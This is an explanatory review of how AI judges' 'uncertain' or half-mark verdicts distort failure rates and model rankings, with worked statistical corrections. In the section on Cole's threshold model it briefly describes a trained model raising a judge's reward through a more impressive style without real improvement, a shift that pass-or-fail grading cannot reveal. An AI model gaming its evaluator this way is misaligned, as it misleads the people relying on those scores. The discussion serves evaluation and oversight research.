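Averaged over the three kinds of removal, GPT-5 mini abstained 49% of the time and Qwen3-VL-8B 54%. Abstaining was reasonable because the judges were missing something they needed, and they did it too rarely. With the image gone, GPT-5 mini still gave scores to 91% of the answers, although the researchers had written the questions so that nobody could answer them properly without the image.

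A judge's abstention rate therefore means little unless the evaluator knows how many of the items the judge could have assessed. A judge with a 17% rate may be abstaining on exactly the right items, or it may be abstaining on items it could assess and confidently scoring items it could not.

When the changes were harmless, the judges almost never abstained, so the extra option didn't cause the kind of hedging that Ling and colleagues observed. The two results may be compatible, because a scale of ten scores plus "N/A" is more like a multiple-choice question than a true-or-false one, and models rarely chose "Unknown" on multiple-choice questions. Neither experiment used the three-way judging prompt, so how much hedging that prompt causes is still unknown.

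### Verdicts that a program changes

A middle verdict may come from a program that checks the judge's reply rather than from the judge itself. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) studied a system that finds passages about a claim and asks a judge whether they support or refute it. The judge, a Qwen 3.5 model with nine billion parameters, can also reply "not enough information". A program then checks the reply against four rules and changes the verdict to "not enough information" if the reply breaks one. For example, a "refuted" verdict stands only if the judge has marked at least one passage as refuting the claim, with a confidence of 0.6 or more.

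The researchers ran the system on 293 claims, using small collections of evidence so that the search would rarely fail. The system's final verdict was "not enough information" for 34 claims that people had labelled as supported or refuted. In 33 of these cases, the judge had received all the evidence that the annotators relied on. It abstained in 15 of the 33 and gave a definite verdict in the other 18, which the rules then overrode.

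The saved replies show how this happened:

- In five cases, the judge contradicted itself. One claim said that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge's reasoning concluded that the evidence refuted this, but it entered "supported" as its verdict. The program detected the mismatch but could only replace the verdict with "not enough information".
- In eight cases, the program asked for an extra check because the claim seemed to report what someone had said, and the check withheld the verdict. Seven of the eight verdicts were right. One claim triggered the check because it said that a county's first coronavirus case "had been declared". Another was about revenue that "goes to states", and the program took "states" for a verb.
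- In three cases, the judge reached the right verdict but hadn't marked any single passage as enough to justify it.
- In the other two, the judge reported conflicting evidence but hadn't identified passages on both sides.

Some of the judge's own abstentions look too cautious, such as when it didn't divide two numbers to check a percentage. Others are easier to defend. For example, the judge saw a passage that described *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as science fiction, and didn't accept this as proof that it wasn't a horror film. The human label was "refuted", but a film can be both. Here the "uncertain" verdict reflects a disagreement about how much proof a verdict needs, and knowing more about the film might not resolve it.

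Across all 293 claims, the rules changed 24 verdicts. They removed ten right verdicts, turned five wrong ones into correct abstentions, and did not affect accuracy in the other nine. The researchers had already used these claims while developing the system, so the proportions may differ on new claims. But anyone who read "not enough information" as the judge's own doubt would have been mistaken in 18 of the 33 cases. Saving the judge's original reply alongside the final verdict would prevent this mistake.

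The balance depends on the judge. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten judges identical evidence, with three of the four rules in force. On claims that people had labelled as supported or refuted, the final verdict was "not enough information" 476 times. The judges produced 391 of these verdicts and the rules produced 85. The total for each judge ranged from 17 to 82 of the 215 claims, and the nine-billion-parameter model had the fewest. On 26 claims, at least seven of the ten judges ended with this verdict, so abstentions cluster on particular items, as errors do. The researchers didn't check whether the evidence was complete in this test, so some of these abstentions may have been justified.

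A scoring rule can turn two confident but conflicting verdicts into a 0.5. In *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026), judges compared each answer with a reference response twice, once in each order. An answer scored 1 if it won both times, 0 if it lost both times, and 0.5 otherwise. A judge that always picked whichever answer came first would give every answer 0.5, even though neither verdict was uncertain.

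Scores for uncertain verdicts pull a model's average towards the middle. Suppose a model wins 80% of the comparisons where the judge reaches the same verdict in both orders. If the judge does so in 90% of all comparisons, the model's average is 0.77. If the judge does so in only half, the average is 0.65. Gondara and colleagues therefore compare averages only when they come from the same judge.

### When 0.5 means "partly right"

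In *AgentJudgeBench*, the benchmark of plans for AI agents, a score of 0.5 meant a partial or minor fault, such as a small mistake in the order of the steps. The instructions included no option for judges who were unsure. Verma and colleagues nevertheless interpret scores of 0.5 as a sign of uncertainty, based on what happened when they reduced the three-level scale to two levels. The table shows each judge's alignment with the program's scores when the judges had the correct plan.

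| Judge | Share of marks that were 0.5 | Alignment, three levels | Alignment, two levels | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 15.2% | 87.6% | 94.7% | 7.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.0% | 87.5% | 95.4% | 7.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.6% | 85.4% | 94.7% | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.2% | 84.8% | 96.6% | 11.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 84.0% | 97.0% | 13.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.2% | 81.7% | 90.0% | 8.3 |

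The ranking changed almost completely. GPT-OSS-20B went from fifth to first, and the rank correlation between the two orders was only 0.03.

Much of this change comes from how the middle marks were converted. Each 0.5 became a 0 if the program's score was below 0.5 and a 1 otherwise, so every middle mark counted as correct. A judge that gave 0.5 to everything would have had a perfect score. The two judges that used 0.5 most often gained the most.

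Verma and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion inflates the scores of judges that hedge, and recommend keeping three levels. But the comparison can't show that these judges were uncertain, because the conversion would have raised their scores whatever their reasons for choosing 0.5. A fairer test would count every 0.5 as a failure, or every one as a pass, regardless of the program's score. With only six judges, the correlation could change a great deal if one or two judges' scores changed.

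Verma and colleagues compared individual marks within the pair of judges that agreed most and the pair that agreed least. In both pairs, at least one judge gave the middle mark, 0.5, in about 95% or more of the disagreements. In the pair that agreed least, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave full marks where GPT-OSS-20B gave half marks in 18% of all cases. The judges rarely contradicted each other outright, and mostly disagreed about whether a fault was serious enough to justify deducting half a mark. Clearer instructions about what counts as a minor fault might therefore reduce the disagreement more than a better judge would.

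### What a second cut-off adds

Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, makes a theoretical case for keeping a "partly met" grade. Cole focuses on training, where a judge's verdicts serve as the reward and a model may learn to raise the reward without improving. In Cole's threshold model, the judge has a hidden score S for how well an answer meets a criterion, but reports only whether S is greater than a fixed cut-off τ, in which case the answer passes.

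Now suppose that training changes every score to

S′ = τ + d(S − τ), where d is any positive number

This stretches the scores away from the cut-off if d is greater than 1 and squeezes them towards it if d is less than 1. No score crosses the cut-off, so the pass-or-fail verdicts all stay the same and can't reveal the change.

If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the share that pass is Φ((μ − τ)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This share fixes only the ratio (μ − τ)/σ, and many combinations of μ and σ give the same ratio. A second cut-off supplies a second equation, and the two together determine both μ and σ. In this example, the cut-offs are at 0 and 1:

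| | Mean | Standard deviation | Not met | Partly met | Fully met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 1 | 50% | 34% | 16% |
| After training | −1 | 2 | 69% | 15% | 16% |

If only "fully met" counts as a pass, the pass rate is 16% both times, but the three grades show that many answers that used to partly meet the criterion now don't meet it at all.

Cole fitted this model to one judge's marks for answers to maths and science problems from two benchmarks, MATH and SciBench. The judge marked seven criteria on each benchmark, which gave 14 scores to stretch one at a time. Every stretch changed the distribution of grades but not the distribution of pass-or-fail verdicts. With 1,024 answers and scores stretched by a factor of 1.5, a statistical test would have detected each change at least 96.5% of the time. That test used both exact distributions, so an evaluator who had to estimate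 them would detect the changes less often.

The proof assumes that scores are normally distributed and cut-offs are fixed. In Cole's training runs, however, the estimated cut-offs moved several times more than chance would explain, even after allowing for ordinary improvement.

Cole also had to describe what ordinary improvement looks like, and assumed that it acts on all the criteria through one shared quality. On MATH and SciBench, this assumption predicted the changes during training better than assuming no change, though only approximately. On HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, it did worse, with an average error in the predicted shares of grades of 0.142, compared with 0.106 for assuming no change. Cole suggests that medical tasks are so varied that training improves some criteria and not others.

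A finer grading scale wouldn't help if a model learned a more impressive style that raised its score on each criterion as much as real improvement would, because the judge's scores would look the same in both cases. Cole constructed an example in which two versions of a model had identical grades but differed by 18 percentage points in predicted accuracy. Distinguishing them would require an outside check, such as labelled answers.

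Judges also don't make full use of fine scales. When Gondara and colleagues had three judges score answers from 0 to 100, each judge used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible values. For one judge, two randomly chosen answers had the same score 14.3% of the time, as they would on a scale with seven equally used levels (1/0.143). By the same measure, the judges' five-point scales were equivalent to three to four equally used levels.

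Cole's argument applies when the middle grade lies between failure and success, as "partly met" does. An "uncertain" verdict on a factual answer does not lie between them, because the answer is either right or wrong. The model could instead represent the judge's confidence, with "uncertain" covering the middle of the range. A second cut-off would then help show how the judge's confidence is distributed, but not how often its confident verdicts are right.

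## What three-way verdict counts reveal about the failure rate

Suppose a judge grades 1,000 answers to factual questions, and every answer is either right or wrong. It returns 750 "correct", 130 "uncertain" and 120 "incorrect" verdicts. To get a single failure rate, the evaluator must decide how to treat the 130 uncertain answers.

| Rule for uncertain answers | Calculation | Reported failure rate |
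|---|---|---|
| Count them as passes | 120 / 1,000 | 12.0% |
| Drop them | 120 / 870 | 13.8% |
| Count each as half a failure | (120 + 65) / 1,000 | 18.5% |
| Count them as failures | 250 / 1,000 | 25.0% |

The highest rate is more than twice the lowest, although the judge and the answers are the same. An evaluator who averages the usual scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 is using the half-failure rule, perhaps without noticing. The average here is 0.815, which implies a failure rate of 18.5%. That rate would be accurate if, for example, half of the uncertain answers were wrong and the errors among the other verdicts cancelled out, but the counts don't show whether either is true.

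### Different failure rates behind the same counts

The table shows three ways to divide the same verdicts between right and wrong answers. Each cell gives the counts of "correct", "uncertain" and "incorrect" verdicts, in that order.

| True failure rate | Verdicts on right answers | Verdicts on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 750 / 130 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 120 |
| 20% | 680 / 80 / 40 | 70 / 50 / 80 |
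| 40% | 560 / 40 / 0 | 190 / 90 / 120 |

Every row adds up to 750, 130 and 120. In the 12% case, the judge never makes a definite mistake and is uncertain only about right answers. In the 40% case, it passes nearly half of the wrong answers, about the same share as Qwen3-14B passed on the solar-cell questions without the answer key.

With no assumptions about the judge, any failure rate from 0% to 100% fits the verdict counts. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the observed data and stated assumptions determine its value, so the failure rate is not identifiable from the counts alone. Running more tests doesn't help, because 100,000 answers with the same verdict percentages would fit the same range of failure rates.

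Having people settle only the uncertain answers does not fully correct the estimated failure rate. In the 20% case, they would find that 50 of the 130 are wrong, which brings the total to 170 failures, or 17%. This estimate is still too low because the unreviewed verdicts include 70 false passes and only 40 false alarms. In the 40% case, the same procedure gives 21%.

### When the range from 12% to 25% is a valid bound

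An evaluator might avoid choosing a rule by reporting that the failure rate is between 12% and 25%. Whether this is true depends on the definite verdicts:

true failures = "incorrect" verdicts + uncertain answers that are wrong + false passes − false alarms

In the 20% case, the number of wrong answers is 120 + 50 + 70 − 40 = 200. If every definite verdict is right, there are no false passes or false alarms. Between 0 and 130 of the uncertain answers are wrong, so the true rate is between 12% (120 of 1,000) and 25% (250 of 1,000).

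The range can also hold when some of the judge's pass or fail verdicts are wrong, if the errors roughly cancel out. False passes can outnumber false alarms by at most the number of uncertain answers that are right, and false alarms can outnumber false passes by at most the number of uncertain answers that are wrong. In the 20% case, there are 30 more false passes than false alarms and 80 of the uncertain answers are right, so the range holds. In the 40% case, there are 190 more false passes than false alarms but only 40 of the uncertain answers are right, so the range does not hold.

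Whether the judge's errors offset each other depends on the tested model as well as the judge. In the 20% case, the judge marks right answers "correct" 85% of the time, "uncertain" 10% and "incorrect" 5%. For wrong answers, the rates are 35%, 25% and 40%. Suppose the same judge, with the same error rates, grades a model that gets half of its answers wrong.

| | Correct | Uncertain | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
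| 500 right answers | 425 | 50 | 25 |
| 500 wrong answers | 175 | 125 | 200 |
| All 1,000 answers | 600 | 175 | 225 |

The range is now 22.5% to 40%, well below the true rate of 50%. For a judge with these error rates, the range contains the true failure rate only when that rate is between about 8% and 30%. A model that fails 2% of the time would get a range of 5.7% to 16%, all of it above the true rate. The range therefore isn't a confidence interval, even though it looks like one.

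### What dropping uncertain answers measures

Dropping the uncertain answers leaves the model's failure rate on only the answers that received a definite verdict. This rate usually differs from the failure rate on all answers.

| True rate, all 1,000 answers | True rate, the 870 answers kept | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 13.8% | 13.8% |
| 20% | 17.2% | 13.8% |
| 40% | 35.6% | 13.8% |

In the 12% case, the reported failure rate is exactly right for the answers kept but too high for the whole suite. In the 20% case, the judge is uncertain about 10% of the right answers and 25% of the wrong ones. Dropping those answers lowers the true failure rate from 20% to 17.2%, and the judge's errors on the rest lower the reported rate to 13.8%. Dropping uncertain answers leaves the true rate unchanged only if the judge is uncertain about the same share of right and wrong answers.

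The same problem arises when an evaluator drops the least confident verdicts, as Chen and Mueller did with 100 of every 500 answers. On TriviaQA, about 70% of the answers were right. Among the 400 that remained, the share of right answers could be anywhere from 62%, if all 100 dropped answers were right, to 87%, if all 100 were wrong. Even flawless grading of those 400 could therefore have missed the accuracy of the full sample by up to 17 points.

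Dropping the answers the judge is uncertain about also distorts comparisons between models, because each model is then scored on a different set of questions. Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong, and the judge's definite verdicts are always right. The first model answers clearly, so the judge reaches a definite verdict on every answer and the reported failure rate is 20%. The second is often vague when it is wrong, and the judge is uncertain about 15 of its wrong answers. Dropping those leaves 5 failures in 85 answers, a reported rate of 6%.

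### A correction for three verdicts

Labelled answers make the failure rate identifiable, by an extension of the two-way correction. Let f be the failure rate, and let p be the share of all answers that receive a given verdict. Let a be the share of right answers that receive it, and b the share of wrong answers. Each verdict then gives one equation:

p(correct) = (1 − f) a(correct) + f b(correct)

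p(uncertain) = (1 − f) a(uncertain) + f b(uncertain)

p(incorrect) = (1 − f) a(incorrect) + f b(incorrect)

The three shares in each group add up to 1, so any two of these equations imply the third. Without labels, the two independent equations contain five unknowns: f, two of the shares for right answers and two of the shares for wrong answers. A two-way judge gives one equation with three unknowns. Allowing "uncertain" adds one equation but two unknowns, which leaves an evaluator without labels slightly further from a solution.

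If a calibration sample supplies the judge's verdict rates for right and wrong answers, only f is unknown, and each equation can be solved for it:

f = (p − a) / (b − a)

The table applies this to the 20% case. The margins of error assume that the rates come from 200 labelled answers, 100 right and 100 wrong.

| Verdict | All answers (p) | Right answers (a) | Wrong answers (b) | Failure rate (f) | 95% margin |
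|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 75% | 85% | 35% | −10 / −50 = 20% | ±13 points |
| Uncertain | 13% | 10% | 25% | 3 / 15 = 20% | ±36 points |
| Incorrect | 12% | 5% | 40% | 7 / 35 = 20% | ±13 points |

Using the "correct" row is the same as counting uncertain answers as failures and then applying the two-way correction, while using the "incorrect" row is the same as counting them as passes first. The two rules give failure rates of 25% and 12% before the correction and 20% after it, so with good labels the choice of rule affects only the precision. The share of uncertain verdicts alone gives a poor estimate of the failure rate, because this judge's rate of uncertainty differs by only 15 points between right and wrong answers. Combining all the verdicts in the best way reduces the margin to about 11 points. Having people label 200 random answers from the suite, without using the judge,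 would give a margin of 5.5 points.

Since one equation is enough to find f, the other can be used as a check. If the counts had been 700, 200 and 100, the three rows would give failure rates of 30%, 67% and 14%. Chance would rarely produce such a mismatch, even with rates estimated from only 200 labels. The judge's verdict rates on the suite probably differ from those on the calibration sample, perhaps because the suite is harder or a vendor has updated the judge.

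Passing this check doesn't prove that the rates carry over. The counts are also 750, 130 and 120 in the 12% and 40% cases. An evaluator who applied the table's rates to either case would get the same wrong answer, 20%, from every row. The check can detect only changes in the judge that produce an impossible combination of counts.

Lee and colleagues describe a different extension, for cases where the truth has as many categories as the verdict. They put the judge's rates in a square matrix and invert it. In a simulation with six grades for conference papers and 200 calibration labels, the judge favoured the middle grades. It gave "weak accept" to 312 papers on average when the true number was 250, and the correction lowered this to 265. For the middle grades, the corrected numbers also varied several times as much between runs. When labels are scarce, they suggest merging rare categories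 or assuming some structure in the judge's errors.

Their matrix method doesn't apply directly when answers are either right or wrong but there are three possible verdicts, because a table with three rows and two columns has no inverse. Letting human labellers also answer "uncertain" would make the table square, but the result would no longer be a failure rate, and there would be no spare equation to check.

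### What several judges add without labels

With more judges, the evaluator has more equations to work with, because each combination of verdicts can be counted. Dawid and Skene (1979) showed in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* how to use such counts for patient records, where several observers may record the same fact differently and nobody knows the true value. Their model gives each observer a separate set of error rates and works with any number of categories, so it can handle three-way verdicts.

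The EM algorithm fits the model by alternating between two steps. It might start by treating the majority verdict as the truth and estimating each judge's error rates from it. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each answer is right, giving more weight to the judges that seem more reliable. It repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. Dawid and Skene call this a "slow but sure" way to find the values that best fit the data.

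The central assumption is that the judges' errors are independent, among right answers and among wrong ones alike. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of three tests for an intestinal infection in sheep, writes out the resulting equations. If b₁, b₂ and b₃ are the shares of wrong answers that three judges flag, and a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the shares of right answers, the equivalent for judges is

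P(all three flag an answer) = f b₁b₂b₃ + (1 − f) a₁a₂a₃

Each of the eight possible combinations has a similar equation. Seven of them are independent because the probabilities add up to 1. The unknowns are the failure rate and two error rates for each judge.

| Two-way judges | Combinations of verdicts | Independent equations | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
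| 4 | 16 | 15 | 9 |

Estimating the failure rate from a single set of answers takes at least three judges, even if each judge can give three verdicts, because two three-way judges give at most eight equations for nine unknowns. Two two-way judges can be enough if there are two groups of answers with different failure rates and each judge's error rates are the same in both groups, which gives six equations for six unknowns.

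Equal numbers of equations and unknowns don't guarantee a single solution. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, a 2008 paper, builds on a theorem by Joseph Kruskal. The theorem implies that three judges give a unique solution, except that the labels can be swapped, if their errors are independent and none of them is guessing. Verdict counts that fit a 20% failure rate also fit an 80% failure rate with judges that are all worse than chance, so the evaluator has to rule out the second possibility by assumption.

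Suppose each of three judges flags 65% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones, as the judge in the 20% case does if "uncertain" counts as a flag. With a true failure rate of 20%, each judge flags 25% of all answers, and any two judges flag the same answer 10.25% of the time. Judges that flag 45% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones would produce the same two figures if the failure rate were 50%. Only the number of answers that all three judges flag can distinguish the two cases. It is about 58 in 1,000 if the failure rate is 20%, and 46 if it is 50%.

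Chance can obscure a difference of 12 answers in 1,000, and shared errors could easily create or hide it. In the extreme case where the three judges always give the same verdict, fitting the model gives perfect accuracy for every judge and a failure rate of 25%, which is just the raw rate. With only three judges, all the equations are needed to solve for the unknowns, so none is left to check for this mistake.

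Medical researchers can sometimes defend the independence assumption by using tests that detect different things. In *Performance of three diagnostic tests for tuberculosis*, one test looks for the live bacterium, another for its DNA and another for a component of its cell wall. Language models don't differ in a comparable way. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* lists two common reasons why medical tests err together. They may work in a similar way, or they may all be less sensitive to mild cases. Both reasons have close parallels in judges that learned from similar text and all struggle with subtle errors. According to the same paper, ignoring this dependence can bias estimates of how accurate the tests are and how common the disease is.

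Kohli tried Dawid and Skene's method on the panel of nine judges whose errors overlapped heavily. On one of the four datasets, the method was less accurate than a simple majority vote. Kohli says this is because it can misestimate error rates when judges are highly correlated.

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) instead models the dependence between judges, which is more realistic but adds unknowns. If the dependence between each pair of two-way judges can differ between right and wrong answers, four judges give 15 equations for 21 unknowns. Five judges give 31 equations for 31 unknowns, but even then there may be more than one solution. An evaluator can reduce the unknowns by specifying which judges depend on each other, but needs some outside reason for the choice.

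Another problem arises when answers can be better or worse, not just right or wrong. *AGORA* (2026) points out that Dawid and Skene's model sorts every item into one of a few classes. If quality is continuous, more data brings the estimate closer to the best-fitting set of classes, which may not describe the answers correctly.

### When rankings are identifiable

Ranking models requires less information than measuring their failure rates. In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) proved that a single judge with unknown error rates can identify the true ranking if the truth and the verdict both have two levels. The judge must be better than chance, and its error rates on right answers and on wrong answers must each be the same for every tested model, an assumption they call strong constancy. The proof also assumes an unlimited number of questions, so it ignores sampling noise.

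The same reasoning works with three verdicts as long as each answer is still either right or wrong. Let A be the model in the 20% case and B the model that fails half the time. The judge has the same verdict rates for both.

| Rule for uncertain answers | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as passes | 12.0% | 22.5% | 10.5 points |
| Drop them | 13.8% | 27.3% | 13.5 points |
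| Count each as half a failure | 18.5% | 31.3% | 12.8 points |
| Count them as failures | 25.0% | 40.0% | 15.0 points |
| True failure rate | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 points |

Every rule puts A first, and every rule understates the difference by at least half.

Vossler and colleagues explain such results with geometry. They plot the shares of the three verdicts as a point in a triangle. One point represents the judge's verdicts on right answers and another its verdicts on wrong answers. Every tested model falls on the straight line between them, and the higher its failure rate, the closer it is to the point for wrong answers. The verdict counts are enough to find the line and the order of the models along it, but not the two end points.

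For models A and B, the end points can lie anywhere on the line where no share is negative, as long as both models are between them. A's failure rate can therefore be anywhere from 0% to 53%, and B's from 20% to 100%. But in every allowed combination, A's failure rate is at least 16 points lower than B's. If the judge treats both models alike, an evaluator can therefore report which model is better and a minimum difference without any labels.

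Testing more models shows the relative size of the differences, such as whether a third model is midway between A and B, but it doesn't locate the end points. If a model falls clearly off the line, the judge doesn't treat all the models alike.

All of this assumes that the judge's verdict rates are the same for every model. If they vary, two models with identical counts of 750, 130 and 120 may fail 12% and 40% of the time. Judges can be more lenient towards some systems than others, as happened with Li's coding agents and the solar-cell systems. Vossler and colleagues also prove a version of the result for judges that favour their own answers. It excludes each judge's verdicts on its own answers and needs at least two judges and four tested models. Each judge must still treat all the other models alike.

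### What changes with three levels

Vossler and colleagues also prove that rankings are no longer identifiable in general with three or more levels, even if the judge treats every model alike. An "uncertain" verdict on a factual question doesn't make the ranking unidentifiable, though, because their definitions apply the number of levels to the true score as well as the verdict, and their proof uses a truth with three levels. For right-or-wrong answers with "abstain" as a third verdict, their diagram shows a line, not a triangle.

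The negative result does apply when answers can truly be partly right. Suppose a fully right answer is worth 1, a partly right one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. A judge's verdicts on model X are 40% right, 20% partly right and 40% wrong, and its verdicts on model Y are 20%, 60% and 20%. Both models average 0.5 on these verdicts. The table shows what their true averages would be under each of two judges that could have produced them.

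| The judge's only kind of error | True average, X | True average, Y |
|---|---|---|
| Calls 10% of partly right answers right | 0.489 | 0.467 |
| Calls 10% of partly right answers wrong | 0.511 | 0.533 |

X is better if the judge is slightly lenient about partly right answers, and Y if it is slightly strict. The verdicts can't show which kind of judge produced them, even though either judge would be accurate and treat the two models alike. The same problem affects rankings from any suite that mixes factual questions with ones that deserve partial credit, or whose judge uses 0.5 for both doubt and partial credit. Rankings of models with very different scores are less vulnerable, because a small error in the judge can't reverse a large lead.

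Vossler and colleagues tested rankings on several benchmarks. On three of them, two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, judged 19 models. The judges could say they were unsure on the two multiple-choice benchmarks. The researchers compared ordinary 95% intervals, which account only for chance in the choice of questions, with intervals that also account for uncertainty about the judges.

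| Benchmark | Levels of truth | Correlation of raw ranking with truth | True rank inside ordinary interval | True rank inside wider interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 2 | 0.92 | 56% | 89% |
| MMLU Pro | 2 | 0.88 | 47% | 100% |
| Omni-MATH | 3 | 0.77 | 37% | 74% |

The raw rankings were fairly good, but the ordinary intervals greatly overstated their certainty. Results were worst on Omni-MATH, which fits the theory but doesn't confirm it, because these olympiad problems differ from the other questions in many ways. The judges themselves also produced the "true" scores for Omni-MATH, using a reference solution.

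The constancy assumption mattered at least as much as the number of levels. Allowing the judges to treat models very differently lowered the new ranking's correlation with the original to 0.77 on MMLU Pro and 0.86 on Omni-MATH, but the correlation stayed above 0.95 on GPQA.

The assumption that judges are better than chance also proved necessary in practice. On MMLU Pro, an alternative model that didn't enforce it estimated that the judges accepted 84% of wrong answers and 63% of right ones. The resulting ranking was almost exactly reversed, with a correlation of −0.89.

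### What an evaluator should report

A report needs all three counts, because a reader who sees only "18.5%" can't recover them or recalculate the rate under a different rule. It should also say which rule produced the rate and whether the judge's prompt defines the middle verdict as doubt, partial credit or both. If the rule drops uncertain answers, the report should state how many it dropped for each tested model.

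The labelled sample matters most for the failure rate itself. The report should state how many answers people labelled, how they chose them, whether they came from the same suite and the same tested model, and how the labels compare with the verdicts. For the 20% case, a random sample of 200 answers might give this result:

| Judge's verdict | Answers in the suite | Answers labelled | Found to be wrong |
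|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 750 | 150 | 14 |
| Uncertain | 130 | 26 | 10 |
| Incorrect | 120 | 24 | 16 |

Scaling each row up to the whole suite gives 70, 50 and 80 failures, which together make up 20% of the suite, with a margin of about 5.0 points. That margin is only slightly smaller than the 5.5 points from the labels alone, but this method needs no rule for uncertain answers and doesn't assume that old error rates still apply.

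If the labels come from another suite, the report should give the judge's verdict rates separately for right and wrong answers, and the failure rate each of the three verdicts implies. Without labels, an evaluator can still report the 12% to 25% range, as long as the report states that it assumes the judge's definite verdicts are right or that their errors roughly cancel.
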